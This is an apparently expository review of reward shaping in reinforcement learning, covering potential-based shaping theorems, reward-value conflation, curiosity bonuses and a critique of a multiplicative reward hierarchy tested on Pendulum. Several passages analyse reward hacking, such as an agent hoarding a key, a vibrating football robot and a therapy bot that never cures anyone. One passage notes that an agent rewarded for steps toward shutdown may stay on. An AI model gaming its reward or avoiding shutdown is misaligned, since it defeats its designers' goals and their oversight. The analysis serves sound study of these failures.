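The correction is the same for every action available in a state, so the action that was best before is still best. In 2003, Wiewiora proved that shaping with a potential is equivalent to starting learning from suitable initial values (recounted in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024). A potential on the key is in effect an initial guess that keys are valuable, which experience can correct, so this kind of sub-reward behaves like the value estimates of the first section. If someone replaces the lock, the agent still loses 1 per step while holding a useless key, and the potential does not offset that loss.

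### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a bonus that depends only on transitions must be potential-based if it is to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the transitions or the base reward. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant is also allowed.) So for any other bonus that depends only on transitions, there is some environment and some base reward for which it changes the best policy.

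A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in some environments. The bonus of 2 for holding a key, for example, did no harm in the first section as long as the lock worked. But establishing that required knowing the size of the food reward, the chance of finding a key and the state of the lock. A designer who knows these things can safely use many other bonuses, but without that knowledge can rely only on the potential-based form. The theorem does not cover Moyo's method, which multiplies the base reward by learned signals.

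Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not potential-based. One of their cases, as Forbes and colleagues retell it, is a robot footballer that received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem permits any potential, including one that does not help the agent learn. Ng and colleagues suggest using the optimal value function, $\Phi = V^*$, where it is known. Klassen points out that every state in the shaped problem then has a value of zero. The best action in each state has an expected reward of 0 and any worse action has a negative one, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose the best action. A designer who already knew $V^*$ would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate.

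One of their experiments is close to a reward hierarchy. An agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. With $n$ flags collected, and an estimated $t$ steps needed to reach the goal directly from the start, the potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t.$$

If $t$ is 40, the agent starts with a potential of $-36$, and each flag raises it by 8. These are sub-rewards for an ordered list of sub-objectives. The agent can't profit from them by going round in circles, because the potential depends on which flags it already has. Forbes and colleagues report that the agent learned more quickly to visit a series of goals when they used estimates of this kind for shaping. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history of states, and shows that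 the guarantee still holds.

Many tasks end after a fixed number of steps, which can break the guarantee because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ doesn't vanish. If the potential is higher when the agent holds a key, the agent could gain by finishing with a key it had no time to use. Grzes solved this in 2017, as Forbes and colleagues describe, by setting the potential to zero at the final step, so that the last shaping reward subtracts any credit the agent still has.

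The other difficulty arises when the designer's potential depends on actions as well as states, for example to advise the agent to open the store. The correction to $Q^*$ then differs between actions, so the agent may choose wrongly unless it first adds the potential back to its estimates, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains.

### A key worth more than food

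Most hand-written sub-rewards are not potential-based. They simply reward the agent for being in a promising state. As Marklund and colleagues note, Sutton and Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that an agent might achieve subgoals without achieving the real goal. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small reward for being in a promising state can ruin the result.

A reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if it equals $(1-\beta)r + \beta V_*$, up to scale and an additive constant. The damage from this conflation is easiest to see in a harder version of the key-and-store problem, where the finding probability is $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the store is worth $M = 100$.

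A full cycle takes an average of 102 steps, with 100 spent searching, one with the key and one at the store. The cycle's total reward is $-1 + 100 = 99$, so the agent averages $99/102$, or about 0.97 per step, which is the most any policy can achieve.

Suppose the designer scores the key at $+5$ instead of $-1$. The full cycle then earns 105, or about 1.03 per step. Holding the key forever averages 5 per step, so the agent that maximizes the new reward finds one key and keeps holding it. Under the base reward, it earns $-1$ per step, the worst possible average in this problem.

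A score of 5 is far more than it takes. Marklund and colleagues derive the condition under which holding the key beats opening the store. If $\hat r$ gives searching a score of 0, the condition is

$$\hat r(\text{key}) > \frac{\epsilon\,\hat r(\text{store})}{1+\epsilon}.$$

With these numbers, any score above 0.99 will do it. The reason is how often the agent can visit each state. It can spend all its time with the key, but at most one step in 102 at the store, so a small reward for the key adds up faster than a large one for food. A bonus of 2 brings the key's score to $+1$, and by this measure it is now ruinous. With $\epsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$ the limit was 1.25, so the same bonus was harmless. (The limits are for average reward. In the harder problem with $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 1.97, because the long search after a meal counts for less.)

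The designer could express the same preference for keys as a potential. A score of $+5$ amounts to a bonus of 6 per step, so let $\Phi$ be 6 when the agent has a key and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent gains 5.94 when it finds a key, loses 0.06 for each further step it holds the key, and loses 6 when it opens the store. If it opens the store on the step after finding the key, discounting reduces the loss of 6 to 5.94, which cancels the gain. If it holds the key forever, the discounted losses also add up to 5.94. Under average reward, with $\gamma = 1$, the agent either gains 6 and later loses 6, or holds the key forever and keeps a one-time gain of 6, which doesn't affect the average over an endless run.

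| Policy | Base reward | Key scored at +5 | Potential of 6 on the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open the store at once | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Find a key and hold it forever | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Never look for a key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are per-step averages. The potential gives the agent a positive signal when it finds a key, which is when it needs that signal to learn, without changing any policy's average. Reward-respecting subtasks, which include the base reward in each sub-objective, are another way to stop the agent from ignoring the reward it loses by holding a key.

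### How little conflation is enough

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues applies even to slight conflation. If $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to at least some fixed degree $\beta_* > 0$ for all $M$ and $\epsilon$, then for large enough $M$ and small enough $\epsilon$, any policy that maximizes the average of $\hat r$ earns an average base reward of $-1$.

Their proof uses $M > 9/\beta_*^2$ and $\epsilon < \beta_*/3$. For a conflation of one part in ten, that means a store worth more than 900 and a finding probability below 1 in 30. These are sufficient conditions, and one can do the calculation exactly for a particular case. In the problem with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, the value of holding a key exceeds the value of searching by $r_*/\epsilon$, or about 97. Mixing value into the reward therefore raises the key's score very quickly:

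$$\hat r(\text{key}) - \hat r(\text{search}) = -(1-\beta) + 97.06\,\beta.$$

This passes the limit when $\beta$ is just over 0.02. A reward function that is 98 per cent correct reward and 2 per cent forecast of future reward can thus produce the worst possible behaviour. In the easier problem with $\epsilon = 1/15$ and $M = 20$, $\beta$ must reach about 0.13.

In the example, the value function is safe and ideal as a potential but disastrous as a reward. The only difference is whether the agent receives the change in value or the value itself. Marklund and colleagues mention the hypothesis that treating means as ends isn't so bad, because it rewards the agent for being in states that people value, so the agent should learn to do the task as a person would. The example shows that this is not true in general.

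### Learning a value where a reward was wanted

A careful designer could avoid writing such a reward by hand, but designers often learn reward functions from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues show that the usual method for doing this can produce full conflation by itself.

In this method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour, $h$ and $h'$, and picks the better one. The learning program assumes that the choice depends on the rewards within the clips:

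$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s'_t)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

It then adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities best fit the recorded choices. Marklund and colleagues model people's concern for the future by adding the value of the clip's final state to the rewards before it, so a person's choice depends on $\sum_t r(s_t) + V_*(s_{\text{end}})$.

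Theorem 2 concerns the simplest such comparisons, in which both clips start in the same state and last a single transition. If the comparisons link all the states and there is unlimited data, the learned $\hat r$ equals the value function plus a constant. Suppose one clip shows an agent finding a key and the other shows it still searching. Both clips begin with the same search, so its reward cancels. The person's preference then depends on $V_*(\text{key}) - V_*(\text{search})$, while the program models it as depending on $\hat r(\text{key}) - \hat r(\text{search})$. Each preference probability corresponds to only one difference, so the two differences must be equal. Comparing opening the store with continuing to hold the key fixes the remaining score in the same way.

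With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, the program would learn that holding a key is worth about 97 more per step than searching. People would choose the key every time, so no real dataset could measure a preference that strong. But the agent will hold on to the key as long as the key's learned score is more than about a hundredth of the store's.

Theorem 3 draws the consequence for the three-state problem. When $\hat r$ comes from these comparisons, the agent that maximizes it earns $-1$ whenever

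$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 1.01. A key is worth fetching only if $M$ is above 1, so the method fails almost as soon as fetching one is worthwhile. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, and Marklund and colleagues expect this to cause the same failure. The theorem covers only the one-transition case and assumes that the person knows the true value of every state.

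A program can sometimes mistake a forecast for reward without harm. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues on the optimal advantage, $A_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one. An agent trained on this quantity as its reward keeps the same optimal policies. This follows from the shaping theorem, because shaping the base reward with $V_*$ as the potential gives the optimal advantage in expectation. However, Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. Errors in a learned reward need not cancel as errors in a potential do, so they can accumulate at every step and change which policies are optimal.

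### Where the problem is severe

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have a high value, and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The store has the first property and the key has the second. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, completing the level has the first property and the top of the ladder has the second. In the game *Private Eye*, an agent with a learned reward function moved left and right below a window where a suspect hid, instead of jumping up to catch him. This case is less clear because the agent sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned function also rewarded the agent for almost catching the suspect, which is a separate error.

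Another hypothetical example, with higher stakes, is a program that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder using a reward function learned from transcripts of human therapists. Good therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion briefly, then for longer and longer periods, so the learned function may reward brief resistance. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the program could earn the most by prompting one brief success after another without curing anyone. The provider would surely notice and fix this, but the reward function might then favor another step toward a cure over the cure itself.

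The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If a person wants an agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown have value, but an agent that receives this value as reward may stay on to keep taking them.

Marklund and colleagues say that Theorem 1 applies only to their three-state example and leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The therapist example is hypothetical, and the games are only two observations. Together, the theorem and these examples give designers good reason to look for the two properties, but they don't show how often conflation ruins real systems.

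### Making curiosity safe

Novelty bonuses are not tied to any particular sub-objective. Researchers call such a bonus intrinsic and the base reward extrinsic, and they usually train the agent on the sum $r_E + \lambda r_I$, where $r_E$ is the base reward, $r_I$ is the bonus and $\lambda$ sets the bonus's weight.

Curiosity can distract an agent just as a key can. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers placed a screen of random images in a maze. An agent rewarded for reaching places where it predicted badly became "addicted" to watching the screen, because the images stayed unpredictable. A version of this problem arose unintentionally with an agent learning to play Pokémon, because parts of the game's scenery flicker.

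Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, approach this as a problem of constraints. Let $J_E(\pi)$ be the base return of policy $\pi$ and $J_{E+I}(\pi)$ its return with the bonus included. They ask for

$$\max_\pi J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

Only policies that are optimal under the base reward satisfy the constraint, so any exact solution preserves the base objective, and the curiosity reward only affects which optimal policy is chosen. But the constraint depends on the best possible base return, which is unknown before training and is what training is meant to find.

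Their algorithm, EIPO, therefore trains a second policy on the base reward alone and uses its return as a stand-in. The curious policy maximizes $(1+\alpha)r_E + r_I$. The algorithm raises $\alpha$, giving the base reward more weight, when the curious policy earns less base reward than the second policy, and lowers $\alpha$ when it earns more. To avoid collecting separate experience for both, the algorithm estimates each policy's performance from the other's behaviour, assuming the two policies are similar.

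Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games with a curiosity bonus for states that a neural network predicts badly. The bonus helped a great deal in *Montezuma's Revenge* and hurt in *James Bond*, and in both games EIPO matched the better of training with and without it. They report the same pattern across all 61 games. This is good evidence that the method works, but in practice its constraint compares the curious policy with the best policy the algorithm has found, which may be poor.

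Forbes and colleagues object that such tuning doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies are preserved, and they return to potentials. Novelty can't be written as a function $\Phi(s)$ of the state alone, because a state is new only until the agent has visited it. Devlin and Kudenko had already shown in 2012 that the potential may also change over time. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any ordinary reward function into a potential, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that it preserves the optimum only for the first action in a sequence. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues' own method shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training. This is safe, but the agent loses the bonus's help for part of the training.

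Forbes and colleagues let the potential depend on anything in the agent's history, including earlier episodes. They prove that the optimal policies stay the same if the potential at the end of each episode is set so that, as with Grzes's correction, the agent's actions cannot change the episode's total bonus. Their methods, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) and a more general version called generalized reward matching, convert an existing bonus into this form with almost no extra computation.

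They tested both in two small grid worlds, Cliff Walking and DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to get through a door. The methods stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training. The proof is stronger than Chen and colleagues', but there is less evidence that the methods are useful, because these environments are much smaller than Chen and colleagues' games. The proof also requires the bonus not to depend on the agent's later actions. This excludes most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for being able to influence its future.

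Lidayan, Dennis and Russell bring curiosity and shaping into a single framework in *BAMDP Shaping* (2024). The name refers to a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the state includes the agent's knowledge of its environment as well as its surroundings. Learning something is then a move from one state to another, and a designer can give a potential to knowledge. The telescoping argument carries over because a Bayes-adaptive process is itself a Markov decision process. (Forbes and colleagues cite a similar result from 2016 for potentials defined on an agent's beliefs.)

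For the store with twenty switches, the potential could rise as the agent rules out patterns. The random screen would stop attracting the agent, since a bounded potential cannot keep rising. A policy in such a process determines how the agent learns, including what it tries and when it stops trying. Preserving the best such policy is more ambitious than preserving the best final behaviour, but that policy is usually too hard to compute.

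### Agents that have not reached the optimum

Guarantees about optimal policies apply directly only to an agent that has found one. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, so the bonuses don't make a half-trained policy rank higher than it would under the base reward. But they still affect which policy the agent has after a given amount of training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the choice of potential can change how fast the agent learns, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy.

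The key-and-store problem gives an idea of how much. In the harder version with $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose a Q-learning agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ starts with all its estimates at 0, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and opens the store the first time it has a key. With a potential of 6 on the key, the immediate loss makes opening the store look bad, so the second time it has a key, the agent waits seven steps before opening it again. By the third time, it has learned enough about the food to open the store at once.

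With a potential of 1,000, the agent holds its second key for 96 steps and its third for 92. Holding is a mistake at every step, but the theorem is still true. Having a key is actually worth about 191, so the agent has to unlearn an initial estimate that is five times too high. If its designer stopped training early, the agent would behave much like one with a corrupted reward.

Bonuses that are not potential-based can do more harm, because more training moves the agent closer to the wrong optimum. A designer can detect this by tracking the base reward separately during training. It should eventually rise with potential-based bonuses and stay low if the agent is approaching the wrong optimum, though nobody can say in advance how long to wait. Even a perfect reward does not determine what the agent learns to want. For example, agents trained where keys were scarce may keep collecting them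 where they are plentiful.

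## A formula that multiplies the base reward by learned signals

Moyo's method adds a second neural network, the "rewarding agent", alongside the acting agent. Both receive the same state. The acting agent chooses an action, while the rewarding agent outputs one or more numbers that serve as sub-rewards. A formula combines these sub-rewards with the base reward $R$, and the acting agent trains on the result. The designer specifies only $R$ and the number of levels, whereas in *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems* the designer decides in advance what each level is about, from safety up to learning.

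With a single signal $r_1$, the acting agent receives

$$r = R\,r_1 + R.$$

Moyo's experiment uses three signals, which he introduces by substituting terms in this equation:

$$r = R\big(r_1(r_2 r_3 + r_2) + r_1\big) + R.$$

Taking out the common factors makes the layers easier to see:

$$r = R\,\big(1 + r_1\,(1 + r_2\,(1 + r_3))\big).$$

The base reward multiplies everything else. If $r_1$ is 0, the values of $r_2$ and $r_3$ make no difference, and if $r_2$ is 0, the value of $r_3$ makes none. The pattern is clearest when each signal is either 0 or 1:

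| $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | What the acting agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | $R$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | $2R$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $3R$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $4R$ |

With a positive base reward, this looks a lot like Maslow's ordering of needs.

### How much of a hierarchy the formula contains

Moyo describes the second network's outputs as linear, so the signals can take any value, positive or negative, not just 0 or 1. He writes that the agent conditions each level on "the maximization of the preceding level", but with such signals the formula requires only that the preceding one isn't zero. With $r_1 = 0.01$, $r_2 = 1000$ and $r_3 = 0$, the multiplier is about 11. With $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 0$, it is only 2. An agent can therefore do better by barely meeting one level and excelling at the next.

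A later signal can also cancel or reverse the effect of an earlier one. If $r_2 = -1$ and $r_3 = 0$, the bracket after $r_1$ equals 0, so changing $r_1$ has no effect. If $r_2$ falls below $-1$ while $r_3$ stays at 0, raising $r_1$ lowers the multiplier.

In this design, the acting agent sees only the final reward, not the separate signals. It receives $2R$ when $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 0$, and also when $r_1 = 0.5$, $r_2 = 1$ and $r_3 = 0$. A single signal equal to $r_1(1 + r_2(1 + r_3))$ would always produce the same reward as all three. The extra levels might make the second network easier to train, but they don't let it produce any reward that a single signal couldn't.

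The nesting also does not make one goal a means to another. All three signals describe the same state at the same moment, whereas a key is valuable because it leads to food later. The formula makes one signal's effect depend on the others, which is closer to ranking goals by priority than to deriving one goal from another. Any link from the key to the food still has to come from the acting agent's value function.

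Moyo considers the nested formula too simple for real-world systems and proposes replacing it with a graph. The second network would output a branching structure of signals. The algorithm would compute a partial reward for each leaf from the signals on its path to the root, then add up the partial rewards. He also suggests giving the second network the agent's actions as well as the state.

Suppose $r_1$ has two branches, $r_2$ and $r_2'$. If each path uses the nested formula, the total is

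$$R\big(1 + r_1(1 + r_2)\big) + R\big(1 + r_1(1 + r_2')\big) = R\,\big(2 + r_1(2 + r_2 + r_2')\big).$$

A graph could represent a key that opens two stores, which a single chain can't do. But a graph counts the base reward once per leaf. If the network outputs five leaves in one state and one in another, the agent gets five times as much reward in the first state for the same base reward, even when every signal is 0. A working version would have to correct for the number of leaves, for example by averaging over them. Moyo leaves the graph for future work.

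### Zero, negative and positive base rewards

Moyo argues that the acting agent can't gain by pursuing $r_1$ at the expense of $R$, because the two are correlated. But the formula does not make them correlated, and a few calculations that he doesn't make show that much depends on the sign of $R$.

Where $R$ is 0, the acting agent receives a reward of 0 whatever the signals are. In the key-and-store problem, searching has a base reward of 0, so no signal can make one way of searching more rewarding than another. The same is true of any task that gives no reward until the agent succeeds, which is the kind of task where an agent most needs sub-rewards.

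A penalty at every step gives the learned signals something to scale. The agent receives a penalty of 1 per step while it holds the key and tries the twenty switches. If $r_1$ fell by 0.05 for each correct switch, this penalty would shrink to zero as the agent approached the right pattern. But the second network has no more information than the acting agent about which switches are correct.

Where $R$ is negative, a larger multiplier means a larger punishment. If the second network marks the key as an achievement with $r_1 = 1$, the agent receives $-2$ instead of $-1$ for every step it holds the key. To make the key attractive, the network would have to output a signal below $-1$. With $r_1 = -3$, for example, the multiplier is $-2$ and the agent receives $+2$ per step. If the store's multiplier stays at 1, this reward exceeds the limit of 1.25 for the easier version of the problem, so under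 average reward the agent would hold the key forever.

The pendulum task has the same difficulty at almost every step. An agent applies a torque to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, the documentation for the simulated task, gives its reward as

$$R = -\big(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,u^2\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright in radians, $\dot\theta$ is the angular velocity and $u$ is the torque. The reward ranges from about $-16.27$ to 0, and it reaches 0 only when the pendulum is upright and still with no torque.

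A pendulum momentarily at rest in the horizontal position, with no torque, has a base reward of $-2.47$. If all three signals are 1 there, the agent receives $-9.87$. It receives the same reward when the pendulum hangs straight down and $r_1$ is 0, so the reward no longer distinguishes the two positions. If the multiplier for hanging down is $-1$, the agent receives $+9.87$ there and only 0 for balancing.

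Moyo writes that the acting agent learns to maximize the signals, but in the only environment where he tests the method, the formula gives the agent a reason to seek states with a low multiplier. The second network could still learn to mark progress with low or negative signals, but then a higher signal would no longer mean that the agent has met a need.

The formula works best with positive base rewards, but even then it does not give the base reward strict priority over the learned signal. A base reward of 10 with $r_1 = 0$ gives the agent 10, while a base reward of 6 with $r_1 = 1$ gives it 12. Under strict priority, the first case would rank higher whatever the value of $r_1$, because its base reward is larger. The formula multiplies $R$ by $1 + r_1$, so doubling either factor has the same effect.

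If the signals stay between 0 and 1, the multiplier lies between 1 and 4, which limits the damage. When $R$ is never negative, a policy's total under the formula is between one and four times its base return. A policy that maximizes this total must score at least as high on it as the best base policy does, so its base return is at least a quarter of the best possible. When $R$ is never positive, as in Pendulum, the maximizing policy's total base penalty is at most four times the smallest possible.

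This limit fails when the base reward changes sign. If the food were worth only 3, fetching a key and opening the store would bring $-1 + 3 = 2$. With a multiplier of 4 on the key and 1 on the store, the same trip would bring $-4 + 3 = -1$. The agent would stop looking for keys and earn nothing, even though every signal was between 0 and 1.

The formula is certain to be faithful if the multiplier is the same positive number everywhere, since that only rescales the base reward. But a constant multiplier doesn't help the agent identify promising states. If the multiplier varies, faithfulness depends on the environment and on what the second network has learned. Unlike reward derived from a potential, the extra reward doesn't cancel out along the agent's path.

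### How does the second network learn?

Moyo describes the training in one clause, saying that he trains "the critic" solely with the global reward $R$. In reinforcement learning, a critic is normally a network that estimates values, and Moyo's acting and rewarding agents each have one. But he also calls the rewarding agent itself the "reward critic", so "the critic" could mean any of the three, with very different consequences.

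If he means that the whole rewarding agent trains on $R$, the agent would have no incentive to inflate the final reward $r$ by outputting extreme signals. If it trained on $r$ instead, it could make its reward arbitrarily large this way. For a pendulum hanging straight down, $r_1 = -1001$ with the other signals at 0 would turn a reward of $-9.87$ into about $+9870$.

However, an ordinary learning rule would then have nothing to work with. Moyo uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the acting agent. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then strengthens the actions that led to better results than expected. For the second network, the "actions" are the signals $x = (r_1, r_2, r_3)$. The acting agent doesn't see them when it chooses what to do, so within a batch they affect neither the base reward nor the next state. The expected base return after any set of signals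 is therefore the same:

$$Q_R(s, x) = V_R(s) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

No signal does better than expected on average, and the updates to the second network are only noise. The signals affect the base reward later, once the acting agent has trained on them. To learn from that effect, the second network would need an outer learning process, which Moyo doesn't describe, to compare signals by how much they improve the acting agent.

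Another version of Moyo's idea, in *Crafting a Reward Function with a Heir-achy of Needs*, avoids this problem by feeding each level's signal back to the agent as part of its state at the next step. The agent at first associates the signals with features of the state at random. Moyo expects it to learn the right associations because these increase the base reward. Since a signal can now change the agent's next action, ordinary training on $R$ can distinguish useful signals from useless ones.

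But the signals might then help because a signal produced at one step and read at the next can serve as a short memory, for example of whether the pendulum was speeding up. That memory could help the agent even if the signals never entered its reward. An experimenter could test this by feeding the signals back while training the agent on $R$ alone.

Moyo's clause might instead refer to the acting agent's value estimate. In that case, the agent's forecasts would concern only the base reward, while its immediate reward would include the signals. In the simplest form of this method, which uses one step of reward and then a forecast, the agent judges an action by

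$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_R(s_{t+1}) - V_R(s_t).$$

In the key-and-store problem, the immediate reward depends only on the current state. The signals therefore add the same amount to $\delta_t$ whether the agent holds the key or opens the store, so they can't change the agent's choice. In Pendulum, the immediate reward varies with the action only through the torque term, which never exceeds 0.004 before multiplication. Moyo's version of PPO also adds $\delta$ from later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Later signals can therefore influence the choice, but mostly those in the near future.

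In principle, a second network trained on $R$ would learn to avoid negative multipliers if it could trace its effect on the acting agent's later base reward, and it could settle on a constant multiplier if nothing else helped. It still could not produce a reward where $R$ is 0. Training on $R$ also would not push it to arrange its signals in levels, since every combination that gives the same multiplier trains the acting agent equally well.

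### The Pendulum experiments

Moyo compared his method with ordinary PPO on Pendulum. He trained five models from different random seeds for a fixed number of steps and evaluated each over 100 episodes. The second network had five layers of 64 units and three outputs. He reports that his method learned faster and more stably and reached a higher reward, citing a plot of rewards averaged over ten episodes at a time. He gives no final scores for this comparison and doesn't say whether the plot shows the base reward or the multiplied one. The two curves are comparable only if both show the base reward.

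The numerical result comes from a separate run in which he added his reward formula to an existing program, the temporally layered architecture (TLA). He reports a mean reward of $-125.0$ (standard deviation 18.3), compared with $-154.9$ (standard deviation 32.0) for the original TLA, and calls this an improvement on the state of the art.

TLA was not the best-scoring method even in its own paper. Patel, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2023), in *Temporally Layered Architecture for Efficient Continuous Control*, compared it with TD3, a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, and TempoRL, which also learns how long to repeat each action. The table gives their averages over ten trials on Pendulum, with Moyo's result added:

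| Method | Mean reward (standard deviation) | Decisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −147.4 (29.7) | 200 |
| TempoRL | −149.4 (44.6) | 139.4 |
| TLA | −154.9 (32.0) | 62.3 |
| TLA with Moyo's formula | −125.0 (18.3) | 38.6 |

Patel and colleagues designed TLA to save computation. A slow policy picks an action and repeats it for several steps (six in Pendulum), while a gate controls when a quick policy takes over. They acknowledge that TLA earns slightly less reward on this task and present this as a worthwhile tradeoff for making fewer decisions. In a later version of the paper, *Optimizing Attention and Cognitive Control Costs Using Temporally-Layered Architectures*, they say TLA matches state-of-the-art performance with a fraction of the computation. HyperAI's leaderboard for the task, *Openai Gym On Pendulum V1*, ranks Moyo's method first, but the only other entry is the original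 TLA.

Moyo's score is still well above TD3's, and his agent made fewer decisions and moved less jerkily than TLA. The strength of this evidence depends on how many models he trained. According to the Hugging Face page for TLA's trained models, its score is a mean over ten seeds, while Moyo mentions only "another run". If he also trained ten models, and both standard deviations describe variation between models, the 30-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which would be reasonable evidence of a real difference. If he trained only one, his standard deviation describes variation between episodes and is little help in predicting whether a second training run would do as well.

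Scores on this task can vary a great deal between episodes because the pendulum starts at a random angle. Gallouédec's *TQC Agent playing Pendulum-v1* lists a score of $-170.67 \pm 96.58$ for an agent trained with another algorithm. If that is the spread between episodes, an average over ten of them has a standard error of about 31, as large as the gap itself. Patel and colleagues have released their trained models and evaluation script, so testing both methods from identical starting positions would take little effort.

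A real improvement could also have a simpler explanation. TLA already changes the base reward by subtracting an energy penalty $p$ whenever the gate turns on the quick policy. If Moyo multiplied the base reward by a constant $c$ before this subtraction, it would affect the gate's best policy in the same way as dividing the penalty by $c$ (leaving aside a further penalty for jerky movement). A value of $c$ below 1 would give the penalty more weight and discourage quick actions. Moyo's agent took 5.5 quick actions per episode, compared with 34.1 for the original. Patel and colleagues found that the penalty strongly affects how TLA learns, and that TLA fails to learn when the penalty is too low. Moyo doesn't say which of TLA's rewards he multiplied or whether he adjusted the penalty.

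Moyo could separate these explanations by replacing the learned signals with a constant multiplier, freezing the second network at its random starting weights, and comparing one signal with three, but he reports none of these tests. Pendulum is also an easy case, because it gives a graded reward at every step and each episode lasts only 200 steps. It does contain a simple sub-objective, since the motor is too weak to lift a hanging pendulum directly and the agent must first swing it back and forth to build up speed. A signal that tracked this build-up would be some evidence of a learned sub-reward. But Moyo doesn't report the values of $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ during training, so readers can't tell whether the three levels came to represent different things.

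## Priority among objectives

In Moyo's formula, a strong learned signal can make up for a smaller base reward, so the base reward doesn't come first. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate reward for each objective, has more precise rules for deciding which objective takes priority.

### Strict, thresholded and weighted priority

Suppose a designer has to choose between three policies for a delivery robot. Safety is the percentage of trips without a collision, and speed is the percentage of trips that arrive on time. The designer could use any of these rules:

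- In a lexicographic order with safety first, speed counts only among policies that tie on safety. The name comes from dictionaries, which compare the second letters of two words only when the first letters match.
- With thresholded priority, safety comes first up to a fixed level, here 90. Speed decides among the policies that reach it.
- With weighted priority, the designer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

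| Policy | Safety | Speed | Lexicographic | Thresholded at 90 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99 | 20 | **chosen** | passes | 119 |
| Steady | 96 | 60 | less safe | **chosen** | 156 |
| Fast | 80 | 100 | less safe | fails | **180, chosen** |

Here a weighted sum can make the same choice as either of the other two rules. If speed has a weight of 1, any weight on safety between 2.5 and 13.3 selects Steady, and any larger weight selects Careful.

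That isn't always possible. If Steady scored only 90 for safety and 50 for speed, the threshold would still select it, but no weighting would, because Steady would need a safety weight below 3.3 to beat Careful and above 5 to beat Fast. Peter Vamplew and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some sensible compromises can't be selected by any weighted sum, even though no other policy beats them on both objectives.

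The natural strict order for a reward hierarchy puts the base reward at the top, as in Chen and colleagues' constraint on curiosity. A hierarchy ordered this way is faithful by definition.

### Why one reward number can't express a strict order

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to say exactly which goals a designer can express as a single reward to be maximized. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then applies. Such preferences amount to maximizing the expected value of some utility function $u$ if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

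- Completeness: the preferences rank any two gambles, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ as good as $C$, there is a probability $p$ at which a gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

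A strict order fails the last of these. Let $A$ be a safe trip that arrives on time, $B$ a safe trip that arrives late, and $C$ a trip that arrives on time but includes a collision. With safety first, $A$ is better than $B$ and $B$ is better than $C$. Suppose the robot can choose between $B$ and a gamble that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. For any $p$ below 1, the gamble carries some chance of a collision, so $B$ is better. At $p = 1$, the gamble is the same as $A$, which is better than $B$. No value of $p$ therefore makes the robot indifferent between the two.

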